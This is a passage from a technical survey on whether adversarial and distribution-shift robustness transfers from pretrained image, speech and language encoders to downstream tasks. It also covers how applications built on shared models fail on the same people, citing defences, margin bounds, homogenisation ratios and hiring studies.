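The two encoders were equally good at the pretraining task, but the joined one was much better at new tasks. Each network had apparently learned different features that were equally useful for ImageNet. The joined encoder takes about four times as much computation to run, and its larger size could explain part of the gain. But in an earlier experiment, four joined networks scored 46.6% on iNaturalist, while a single wide network with as many weights scored 37.3%, so size alone does not explain the gain.

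Misleading clues in the pretraining data can also keep a model from learning useful features. Yang and colleagues cite two image tests in which an easy but irrelevant clue matched the label 99% of the time during pretraining. A new head trained on balanced data reached 94% and 81% accuracy, while networks trained on balanced data from the start reached 97% and 90%. Most of the useful information was still in the encoder, but a new head could not recover all of it.

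An application is therefore likely to inherit robustness mainly to shifts that pretraining covered, and only for tasks whose features φ already contains. Meeting both conditions separately may not be enough. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which objects appeared in which image styles in CLIP's training data. Adding a style to that data did not always help CLIP recognise objects that had never appeared there in that style.

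## Adversarial robustness from the encoder to its tasks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. If the change works by moving the input's embedding, it may affect every application of the encoder, including ones the attacker has never seen. A developer who makes the embedding hard to move might therefore protect all of these applications at once.

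Researchers usually limit how much an attack on an image may change each pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255. An attack strength of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8, which people rarely notice. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy under attack.

### Movement and margin

Take a linear head that gives each class j the score w_j · φ(x) + b_j and chooses the class with the highest score. If it chooses class y, its lead over another class j is

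g = (w_y − w_j) · φ(x) + b_y − b_j.

An attack δ moves the embedding by r = φ(x + δ) − φ(x), so the lead becomes g + (w_y − w_j) · r. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The new lead is therefore at least

g − ‖w_y − w_j‖ · ‖r‖,

which stays positive as long as

‖r‖ < g / ‖w_y − w_j‖.

The right-hand side is the distance from φ(x) to the boundary between the two classes. The input's margin is the smallest such distance over all the other classes. If the embedding moves by less than the margin, the prediction cannot change.

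Suppose no permitted attack can move an image's embedding by more than 0.3. The prediction is then safe in an application where the image has a margin of 0.5, but not guaranteed to be safe in one where its margin is 0.1. The attack may still fail in the second application, because moving the embedding parallel to the boundary does not change the prediction. The limit of 0.3 depends only on φ, so all linear heads share it, but each head has its own margins.

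Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this condition and tested it on real encoders. In one test, 42.2% of images withstood the attack, including all of the 13.4% that met the condition. The condition therefore missed most of the robust predictions. It was not a strict guarantee in these tests, because the researchers estimated the largest movement by attacking the encoder, and an attack can miss the worst case.

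They also proved a limit on how much an attack can raise a head's average loss:

increase in loss ≤ C · L(W) · S.

S, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the average over a set of images of the largest movement that an attack can cause. C depends on the type of loss, and L(W) measures the size of the head's weights. In the same test, C was 2, L(W) was 4.4 and S was 0.98, which gives a limit of about 8.6. The loss rose by only 0.74, so the limit is loose. But S requires no labels, so a developer can calculate it before training a head. Keeping the weights small also lowers the limit. With a penalty on large weights, L(W) fell to 2.1 and the rise in loss fell to 0.46.

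### Perturbations computed without knowing the task

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) computed perturbations using only the encoder, without labels, captions or any knowledge of the application. They then measured how much the perturbations reduced performance on several tasks.

| Task | Encoder | Attack strength | Without attack | Under attack |
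|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 98.4% of attacks succeeded |
| Zero-shot classification | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8/255 | – | 0% accuracy |
| Finding an image's caption | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 99.8% of attacks succeeded |
| Writing a caption (similarity to human captions) | CLIP ViT-L | 8/255 | 1.29 | 0.07 |
| Segmentation (overlap with the correct regions) | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 8/255 | 0.420 | 0.008 |
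| Depth estimation (error) | DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 8/255 | 0.49 | 1.46 |

The margin argument covers only linear heads, but the captioning system, BLIP-2, which passes the encoder's output to a language model, failed too. An attack designed for depth estimation did more harm than the general attack, raising the error to 2.60, but one designed for segmentation did not.

The study shows that an attacker who has the encoder needs to know little about what others have built on it. It does not show that a single altered image can defeat several applications, because each task used its own images. The perturbations did much less harm to other encoders, so the fragility was mostly specific to the encoder they were computed on. When the researchers computed them on CLIP and used them against three other models, the attack on caption search succeeded in only 2 to 6% of cases.

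### Adversarially trained image encoders

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly compute attacks on the model and train it to resist them. This takes a lot of computation. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites a small image network that takes one hour to train normally and 20 hours to train adversarially. Adversarially training an encoder once would take much less computation than repeating the process for every application.

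In a small controlled test, Nern and colleagues trained a network to predict the orientation of simple shapes, then trained new heads to predict their size and position. One round of adversarial training protected all four tasks. Under attack, the sensitivity score was 23.80 after ordinary training and 2.29 after adversarial training. The heads' loss, adjusted for the size of their weights, rose by 1.20 to 3.32 with the ordinary encoder and by only 0.02 to 0.10 with the adversarially trained one.

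They also tested two larger encoders. One was adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and the other was an ImageNet encoder that Salman and colleagues trained in 2020. They trained the new heads, and did any fine-tuning, on clean images only. The last two columns give clean and robust accuracy.

| Encoder (attack strength) | Task | Sensitivity before fine-tuning | Frozen encoder | Whole model fine-tuned |
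|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% |
| ImageNet (1/255) | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet (1/255) | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% |
| ImageNet (1/255) | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

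Much of the frozen CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness carried over to all three tasks. The frozen ImageNet encoder did well on Intel Image, which contains photographs of landscapes and buildings, but had no robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, even against a very weak attack. Fashion-MNIST contains tiny grey pictures of clothing, which the researchers had enlarged about ninefold in each direction. The encoder's sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. An encoder's stability therefore carries over only to tasks whose images are similar enough to those used in adversarial training.

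#### Fine-tuning a robust encoder

Full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy in all six cases, but its effect on robustness depended on how stable the encoder was beforehand. On CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-100 encoder's sensitivity rose from 0.98 to 8.93, and robust accuracy fell to almost zero. On Fashion-MNIST, the ImageNet encoder's sensitivity fell from 53.2 to 9.0, and robust accuracy rose from 0 to 63.5%. The movement limit holds for a fixed φ, so a developer who fine-tunes φ has to measure it again.

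Training the head first reduces feature distortion under natural shifts, but it did not reliably improve adversarial robustness. With the ImageNet encoder, it gave the highest robust accuracy on all three tasks. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, freezing the encoder was always best, and head-first training beat ordinary fine-tuning only on Intel Image (27.1% against 7.5%). Nern and colleagues suggest that a low sensitivity score favours freezing the encoder and a high one may favour fine-tuning. This rule is tentative because it rests on only two encoders and two very different attack strengths.

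#### A more stable CLIP

*Robust CLIP* (2024) describes FARE, which makes CLIP more stable and is meant to keep existing applications working. It fine-tunes CLIP without labels so that attacked images keep embeddings close to the original ones. In a test with attacks of size 4/255, the average embedding loss, which grows as embeddings move, was 903.8 for the original CLIP, 335.0 for an earlier method called TeCoA, and 81.9 for FARE. Both methods also changed the embeddings of clean images, but FARE changed them much less (47.6 against 292.7).

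The FARE encoder worked in LLaVA-1.5 13B, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest of the model. Its results on clean images were much closer to the original CLIP's than TeCoA's were. The researchers did not attack the 13B model because that would have taken too much computation, so the test shows that the encoder is compatible with the model but not that it is robust there.

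### A defence that combines three encoders

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, tried to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. Their defence, ZePAD, uses two public encoders with adversarial fine-tuning and a third that the defender trains on clean images only. Each encoder has its own head, and the final answer is a weighted average of the three predictions. If a head's highest class probability is p, its weight is proportional to

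p · e^(3(p − 0.5)).

A head with 90% confidence therefore gets about six times the weight of one with 50% confidence. The adversarially trained heads should be more confident than the clean head on attacked images and less confident on ordinary ones.

To test transfer, the researchers did the adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and used the result for five other tasks. The table gives averages over 11 types of pretrained encoder, at an attack strength of 10/255.

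| Task | Clean accuracy, undefended → ZePAD | Robust accuracy, undefended → ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (objects) | 82.6% → 84.9% | 52.0% → 73.2% |
| Animals-10 | 88.5% → 92.1% | 54.2% → 73.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.2% → 83.3% | 17.2% → 55.0% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1% → 65.3% | 33.2% → 51.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4% → 77.1% | 13.1% → 59.5% |

Without a defense, one type of attack can affect tasks built on the same encoders unevenly. Traffic signs had higher clean accuracy than ImageNet20 but only about half the robust accuracy. Different margins could explain this, and the attack may also have moved the embeddings further for some kinds of image.

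Clean and robust accuracy both rose on every task, but adversarial training explains only part of the improvement. In a test with one encoder on Animals-10, robust accuracy was 35.5% without a defence and 74.7% with ZePAD. Combining three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 59.4%, about 60% of the full gain. The attack targeted one encoder, so the others could often outweigh its errors. The gain in clean accuracy came from the third encoder. Without it, clean accuracy was slightly below the undefended level. In a separate comparison, replacing ZePAD's special weighting with a plain average lowered robust accuracy by only about 2 points.

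In the researchers' hardest test, the attacker knew both public encoders but not the third. An attacker who targeted all three together might do much more harm. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell from 79.5% to 57.8% when the researchers increased the attack strength from 10/255 to 16/255. Many earlier defences failed under stronger attacks by other researchers, so these figures are probably optimistic.

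### Speech encoders and heads that use several layers

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from speech. Applications of speech encoders often use a mixture of all the encoder's layers, with weights that each task learns for itself:

z = Σ_l α_l q_l.

Here q_l is the output of layer l, averaged over time and rescaled, and the weights α_l are non-negative and add up to 1. A defence that stabilises only the last layer may not help a task that relies on earlier ones. If an attack can move the last layer by 0.1 and an earlier layer by 0.9, it could move a task's mixture of the two, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, by up to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The mixture can never move further than the layer that moves most, so a limit on that layer's movement also limits the movement of every possible mixture.

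Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, built a defence on this idea in two stages:

1. Before choosing a task, train the encoder on 100 hours of unlabelled speech so that attacks move its layers less. The training puts most weight on the least stable layers and keeps clean representations close to the original ones.
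2. For each task, learn the layer weights and a linear head from clean data. Then adjust only the head to enlarge its margins, again without adversarial examples.

They tested three encoders on four tasks, with the attack 30 decibels quieter than the speech, or about 3% of its amplitude. An answer counted as robust only if it stayed correct under all four attacks, two of which the researchers designed specifically against their defence. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent, first for the ordinary encoder and then for the defended one.

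| Task | Wav2Vec2 Large | HuBERT Large | WavLM Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95.2 / 5.5 → 92.3 / 67.4 | 94.2 / 5.9 → 91.2 / 69.4 | 96.1 / 7.5 → 93.1 / 71.6 |
| Speaker's intent | 94.1 / 2.7 → 91.6 / 66.7 | 97.0 / 4.6 → 94.5 / 72.5 | 96.7 / 3.1 → 94.4 / 71.1 |
| Speaker's identity | 87.6 / 0.5 → 83.6 / 37.7 | 90.6 / 0.7 → 86.8 / 41.5 | 94.3 / 0.8 → 90.9 / 44.4 |
| Emotion | 67.5 / 0.8 → 64.0 / 29.6 | 68.9 / 0.9 → 65.5 / 32.7 | 71.2 / 1.3 → 67.7 / 34.0 |

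Robust accuracy rose in all 12 cases, by 50.4 points on average, while clean accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The first stage provided 46.4 points of the gain in robust accuracy. When the researchers stabilised only the last layer, the gain was less than 25 points, and most earlier layers became less stable than under the other methods they compared.

The benefit still depended heavily on the task. With the same Wav2Vec2 encoder, robust accuracy was 67.4% for keywords and 29.6% for emotions. There were four emotions, so always giving the same answer would score about 25% if they were equally common. The emotion classifier therefore kept almost none of its accuracy above that baseline under attack.

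Another test shows why stability is not enough. When Mousavi and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve clean representations, attacks moved the layer mixture 93% less than in the ordinary encoder, compared with 82% less under the full first stage. Yet robust accuracy was 30.3 points lower than with the full first stage, and clean accuracy was 18.7 points lower. An encoder can become stable by giving different inputs similar representations, but then the head has little margin or cannot separate the classes.

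Separate adversarial training for each task still produced more robust models. On Wav2Vec2 it reached an average of 63.0%, against 50.4% for the shared defence. But it took 10.7 GPU hours per task, while the shared defence took 18.9 hours once plus 0.37 hours per task, and so needs less GPU time in total for two or more tasks.

### Theories of inherited robustness

The margin argument explains why a stable encoder helps its heads, but not why adversarial pretraining should make an encoder both stable and useful. Xing and colleagues studied this question in a two-layer network. In their model, each input combines a few active features out of many, and every feature helps determine the answer.

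Ordinary training can reach nearly the lowest possible loss with hidden units that each respond to several features. When one of these features switches a unit on, an attacker can use the unit to imitate its inactive features. Adversarial training favours "purified" units that respond to only one or a few features, so an attacker can affect little beyond the features that are already active.

The harm from an attack is proportional to the length of the vector of feature weights that the attack can reach. With 100 features of weight 1, four of them active, this length is √4 = 2 if every unit is pure and could be as high as √100 = 10 if the units are mixed. If pretraining purifies the units completely, training on clean data is enough to make a new task robust.

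The theory also covers contrastive pretraining, where the purifying effect comes from pairs of different inputs. It assumes independent features, hidden units that do not respond to weak signals, and output weights that are not trained freely during pretraining. It describes the best solution to the training problem but does not show that training a large network would find it.

#### New tasks learned from examples in the prompt

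In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) asks whether robustness can carry over without training even a new head. In in-context learning, a transformer receives labelled examples of a new task in its prompt and classifies another input without changing its weights. An earlier result by Kumano and two co-authors covered only single-layer transformers and a narrower type of data, and did not directly bound the error rate.

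In the newer model, an input with label y = +1 or −1 is

x = y U a,

where a follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Both are the same for every task. U is a random rotation that differs between tasks, so each new task is the same problem seen from a new angle. The attacker may change the input to be classified, but not the labelled examples.

Before rotation, the best ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, and the best robust classifier has weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attack strength. Suppose a has two independent features, with means 1 and 0.1 and variances 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies heavily on the second feature, which has a small mean but varies little. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.1, so the classifier relies mainly on the first feature, which has the larger mean.

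This value of τ is right for attacks of length up to 0.51. An attack of that length can change the ordinary classifier's score by 5.1, although that classifier's average score for the correct label is 2. It can change the robust classifier's score by 0.26, about half of that classifier's average of 0.51.

Kumano proved that an adversarially pretrained transformer can learn the robust rule for a new task from clean examples. With T pretraining tasks and N examples in the prompt, the gap between its robust error and the lowest possible one is, with high probability, at most a constant times

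1/√T + 1/N.

The number of layers must be at least r. In simple cases, r is the number of different variances among the features that carry information about the label. If r is 2 or more, a transformer with ordinary pretraining keeps a fixed gap, no matter how many tasks and examples it gets.

These transformers differ greatly from real language models because their attention is linear, their data follow a normal distribution, and all tasks share the same mean and covariance. The attack must also be smaller than the length of μ. The main proof assumes that training finds the best possible weights. Another proof shows that gradual training reaches them, but only in a simplified two-layer case.

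Kumano also tested ordinary six-layer transformers on pairs of image categories that had not appeared in pretraining.

| Images | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

Adversarial pretraining clearly helped, but the result for Tiny ImageNet is barely useful, because always choosing the same category would score 50% on these two-way tasks. The transformers also received only a 512-number summary of each image. The attacks changed those numbers, by a total length of up to about 2.3, so their strength can't be compared with the pixel limits in the other studies. No experiment has yet tested this kind of transfer at the scale of current language models.

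### The price in clean accuracy

Kumano proved that some loss of clean accuracy can remain in this model even with unlimited data, because the robust classifier gives less weight to small, precise features that help on clean inputs. In a simulation with 1,000 examples per prompt, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 77.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%.

The loss in clean accuracy can be much larger. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier defence, Gen-AF, that raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. With these figures, an application would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than a third of its inputs were adversarial. For the speech defence, with its average gain of 50.4 points and loss of 3.2, the threshold is about 6%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but a mistake that an attacker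 chooses may be much more harmful than an accidental one.

When the provider makes a shared encoder robust, this drawback affects every application, including those that nobody is likely to attack. The provider could offer both the robust encoder and the original, as with the repair that made CLIP less dependent on text.

### Other kinds of attack

A limit on movement applies only to the kinds of changes that researchers considered when they measured it. Mousavi and colleagues tested small digital changes to sound recordings, and their defence remained the best of those compared when they varied the loudness of the attack between 24 and 36 decibels below the speech. They did not test attacks played through a loudspeaker. Silva and colleagues note that a sticker with a word on it can make CLIP respond only to the text in an image. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8 steps, so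 the limits measured for small changes do not cover it, nor do they cover differences in a hospital's stain or scanner.

Encoders with similar defences may have similar remaining weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B that differed only in their vision encoder. Attacks computed on the ordinary CLIP encoder had almost no effect on versions with robust encoders, including FARE and TeCoA. Attacks computed on one robust encoder carried over to the others more often. A developer who replaces one robust encoder with another may therefore gain less protection than they would expect from the difference in training methods.

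## Whether applications built on one model fail together

Two applications can inherit the same flaw from a pretrained model and still fail on different people, because each has its own head and task. The harm is more serious if they fail on the same people. Someone wrongly turned down by one bank's software can try another bank, but this does not help if every bank's software makes the same mistake. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) calls it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Later researchers also apply the term to systems that share only some components, such as training data or a pretrained model.

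### The homogenisation ratio

To measure how often applications fail together, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the ratio

H = (share of people whom all k applications fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k),

where f_i is the error rate of application i. The denominator is the share of people whom all the applications would fail if their errors were independent.

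Suppose three applications each make errors on 10% of people. If the errors are independent, all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of people. If all three fail 2% of people, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 20. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as expected from independent errors.

The highest possible ratio depends on accuracy. If three applications each fail on 10% of people, all three can fail together on at most 10%, so their ratio cannot exceed 100. If each fails on 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 4. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports error rates for three commercial systems on each of 11 data sets, and these rates show how much accuracy matters. Four of the data sets appear here. The expected rates, the ratios and the last column are calculated from the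 published figures.

| Task | Error rates | All fail, expected | All fail, observed | Ratio | Share of the best system's errors that all three made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| Spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| Emotions in faces | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 4.1 | 42% |
| Film reviews | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

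The ratio for spoken commands is more than 50 times the ratio for spoken digits, yet in both cases all three systems shared slightly more than half of the best system's errors. Ratios are therefore best compared between systems of similar accuracy. On all 11 data sets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Toups and colleagues could not find out why, because the companies disclose little about what their systems are built from.

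### Sharing data and sharing a pretrained model

Bommasani and colleagues expected applications to fail together more often the more components they shared. They first tested shared data, using German loan contracts and US census records. For each person, separate models predicted two or three things, such as employment and health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a different sample of the same size. Learning from the same people usually gave a higher ratio, although the error rates were almost identical. There were exceptions, partly because few people are failed by every model and their number varies from run to run.

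In the census data, the ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. A fairness test that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every application fails.

The results for shared pretrained models were mixed. In one experiment, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings and whether they were wearing a necklace. Some models used CLIP with only a new head, some used a fully fine-tuned CLIP, and others had the same architecture but were trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch had the highest ratio, although Bommasani and colleagues had expected them to have the lowest. Those with only a new head came next, and the fine-tuned ones had the lowest.

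A possible reason is that the models trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader pretraining data made its versions less likely to do so. The models trained from scratch also had much in common, since they all learned from the same photographs.

The second experiment used the language model RoBERTa for four text classification tasks. Training only a new head again gave a higher ratio than fine-tuning all the weights. A third method, which updates only the bias terms, leaves 99.92% of the pretrained weights unchanged, but its ratio was about the same as for full fine-tuning. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor predictor of how often applications fail together. The four tasks used texts about different people, so this experiment could compare only groups, defined by whether a text contained more male or more female words.

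The two experiments show that sharing a pretrained model does not necessarily raise the ratio, and that how developers adapt the model affects it. Neither experiment compared two applications of one pretrained model with two applications of different pretrained models, which would be the most direct test.

### Errors that language models have in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether models from different companies make different mistakes. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

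On HELM questions that both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Unlike the homogenisation ratio, this measure only covers joint failures and records whether the mistakes are identical. The random baseline is too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others.

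In a regression, pairs of models on Hugging Face agreed 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same company. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average ones. As models from different companies improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

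Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends that auditors measure how similarly models behave and check this against actual failures.

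Copies of a single model have even less independence. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the errors that a model made in separate, independent runs. Across four model families, these errors had an average correlation of 0.679. By a standard formula, n forecasters with an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of one model are therefore worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4. In a prediction market with ten agents that all ran on the same model, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone (70.2%).

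Different models can fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote among five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

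Shared errors also make models less reliable for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Some graders especially overrated models from their own company.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from 20, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, they would all reject the same 75%.

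Real hiring data show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and a classifier for each position uses the results to recommend them or not. The classifiers share most of their input data, because 12 of the games are the same for every position and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days. This setup resembles several heads on one encoder, although it involves no pretrained model.

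Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. The classifiers rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if their decisions were independent, only about 0.02% of these applicants would be rejected for all ten positions. This estimate is rough because some positions are more selective than others. In a simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected for every position to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

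However, a rejection can be correct, and some applicants may have suited few of the jobs they chose. If everyone had applied for every position, each person would have received at least one recommendation.

### A shared model, shared data or hard inputs

Applications can fail on the same input because they use the same pretrained model, because they learned from the same data, or because the input is hard for any system. For example, three diagnostic tools that share neither a model nor training data could all misread a blurred X-ray.

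Hard inputs alone can produce a high ratio. Toups and colleagues calculated that they could explain the joint failures of the commercial systems if about a quarter of inputs had roughly 3.5 times the average error rate. For three applications with 10% errors, this means 35% errors on the hard quarter and 1.7% on the rest. Even if the errors within each group are independent, all three applications fail on

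0.25 × 0.35³ + 0.75 × 0.017³ ≈ 1.07%

of inputs, which gives a ratio of about 11. Toups and colleagues consider such large differences in difficulty extreme, so they think difficulty is only part of the explanation. Photographs of faces whose emotions people disagreed about were more likely to defeat all three systems, but so were some that people found easy.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the language-model data with a correction for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

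Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, and a_i is how strongly the answer depends on ability. Jo and colleagues subtracted this predicted chance from each actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated the differences. Most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

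But this correction can hide real dependence. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent, because the method treated questions that they all got wrong as hard. When the researchers added other companies' models, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. Among the more varied models on Hugging Face, clusters remained that matched the models' developers and families better than they matched subjects such as mathematics. Jo and colleagues also proved that a statistical model with enough hidden factors can make any pattern of agreement look independent. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which factors to correct for, and test whether their conclusions survive other reasonable choices.

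Where researchers can build the applications themselves, a controlled experiment would separate the causes better:

- To measure the effect of the pretrained model, build some sets of applications on one model and others on several models of similar accuracy, with the same task data throughout.
- To measure the effect of task data, keep the pretrained model fixed and train the applications on either the same examples or separate samples.
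- To control for difficulty, test every set on the same people. Hard inputs then affect all the sets, so a difference between sets is evidence of an effect of sharing.

Applications of one pretrained model also share its pretraining data. Separating the effect of the model from that of the data requires several models pretrained on the same data from different random starts. Researchers usually cannot do this for commercial systems and have to estimate how difficult the inputs are from human judgements or from a wide range of unrelated models.

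### The case for a shared base

A more accurate shared model can harm fewer people even if all its failures coincide. The table compares two extreme cases for 1,000 people who each use three applications.

| | Separate models, 10% errors, independent | One shared model, 5% errors, always the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 300 | 150 |
| People with at least one wrong decision | 271 | 50 |
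| People whom all three applications fail | 1 | 50 |

The choice between a shared model and separate ones depends on how much worse it is to fail in every application than in one. If one or two failures count as one unit of harm each, the shared model does less harm overall unless failing in all three applications is more than about six times as bad as failing in one. It might be that bad for a job or a loan. The comparison also makes separate models look better than they are, because real ones often fail together. Human experts do too: on 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors coincided more than two diagnostic models' errors did.

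In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, the accuracy and variety of the models both affected the quality of hires. Firms made the best hires when each used a recent model from a different company, even though these models' rankings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate for each user alone.

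Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger of exclusion is overstated. If three people compete for two jobs, one will be left without a job whatever algorithms the firms use. This argument works when the number of jobs is fixed, but not for medical diagnosis, where a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis for another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms provide more information than a single one of similar quality. A shared system that combined several algorithms could keep this advantage, but they are unsure whether that is practical.

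They also point out that bias is easier to find and remove when all decisions depend on one algorithm. Similarly, the provider of a shared encoder can repair it once for many applications, as with the pathology encoders, although each application still needs testing afterwards. Separate providers may have little reason to fix failures they share. When one of the commercial systems improved, cases that both of its competitors had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but, on average, only 10% of those it did correct.

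A shared model makes repair easier only if someone notices the joint failures. Bommasani and colleagues warn that noticing them requires linking one person's results across several organisations, which privacy rules may prevent. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that changing the prompt made even a single model's decisions vary somewhat, so users of a shared model can add some variety themselves. It also found that few people received a negative decision from every model, although the models' decisions were clearly similar.
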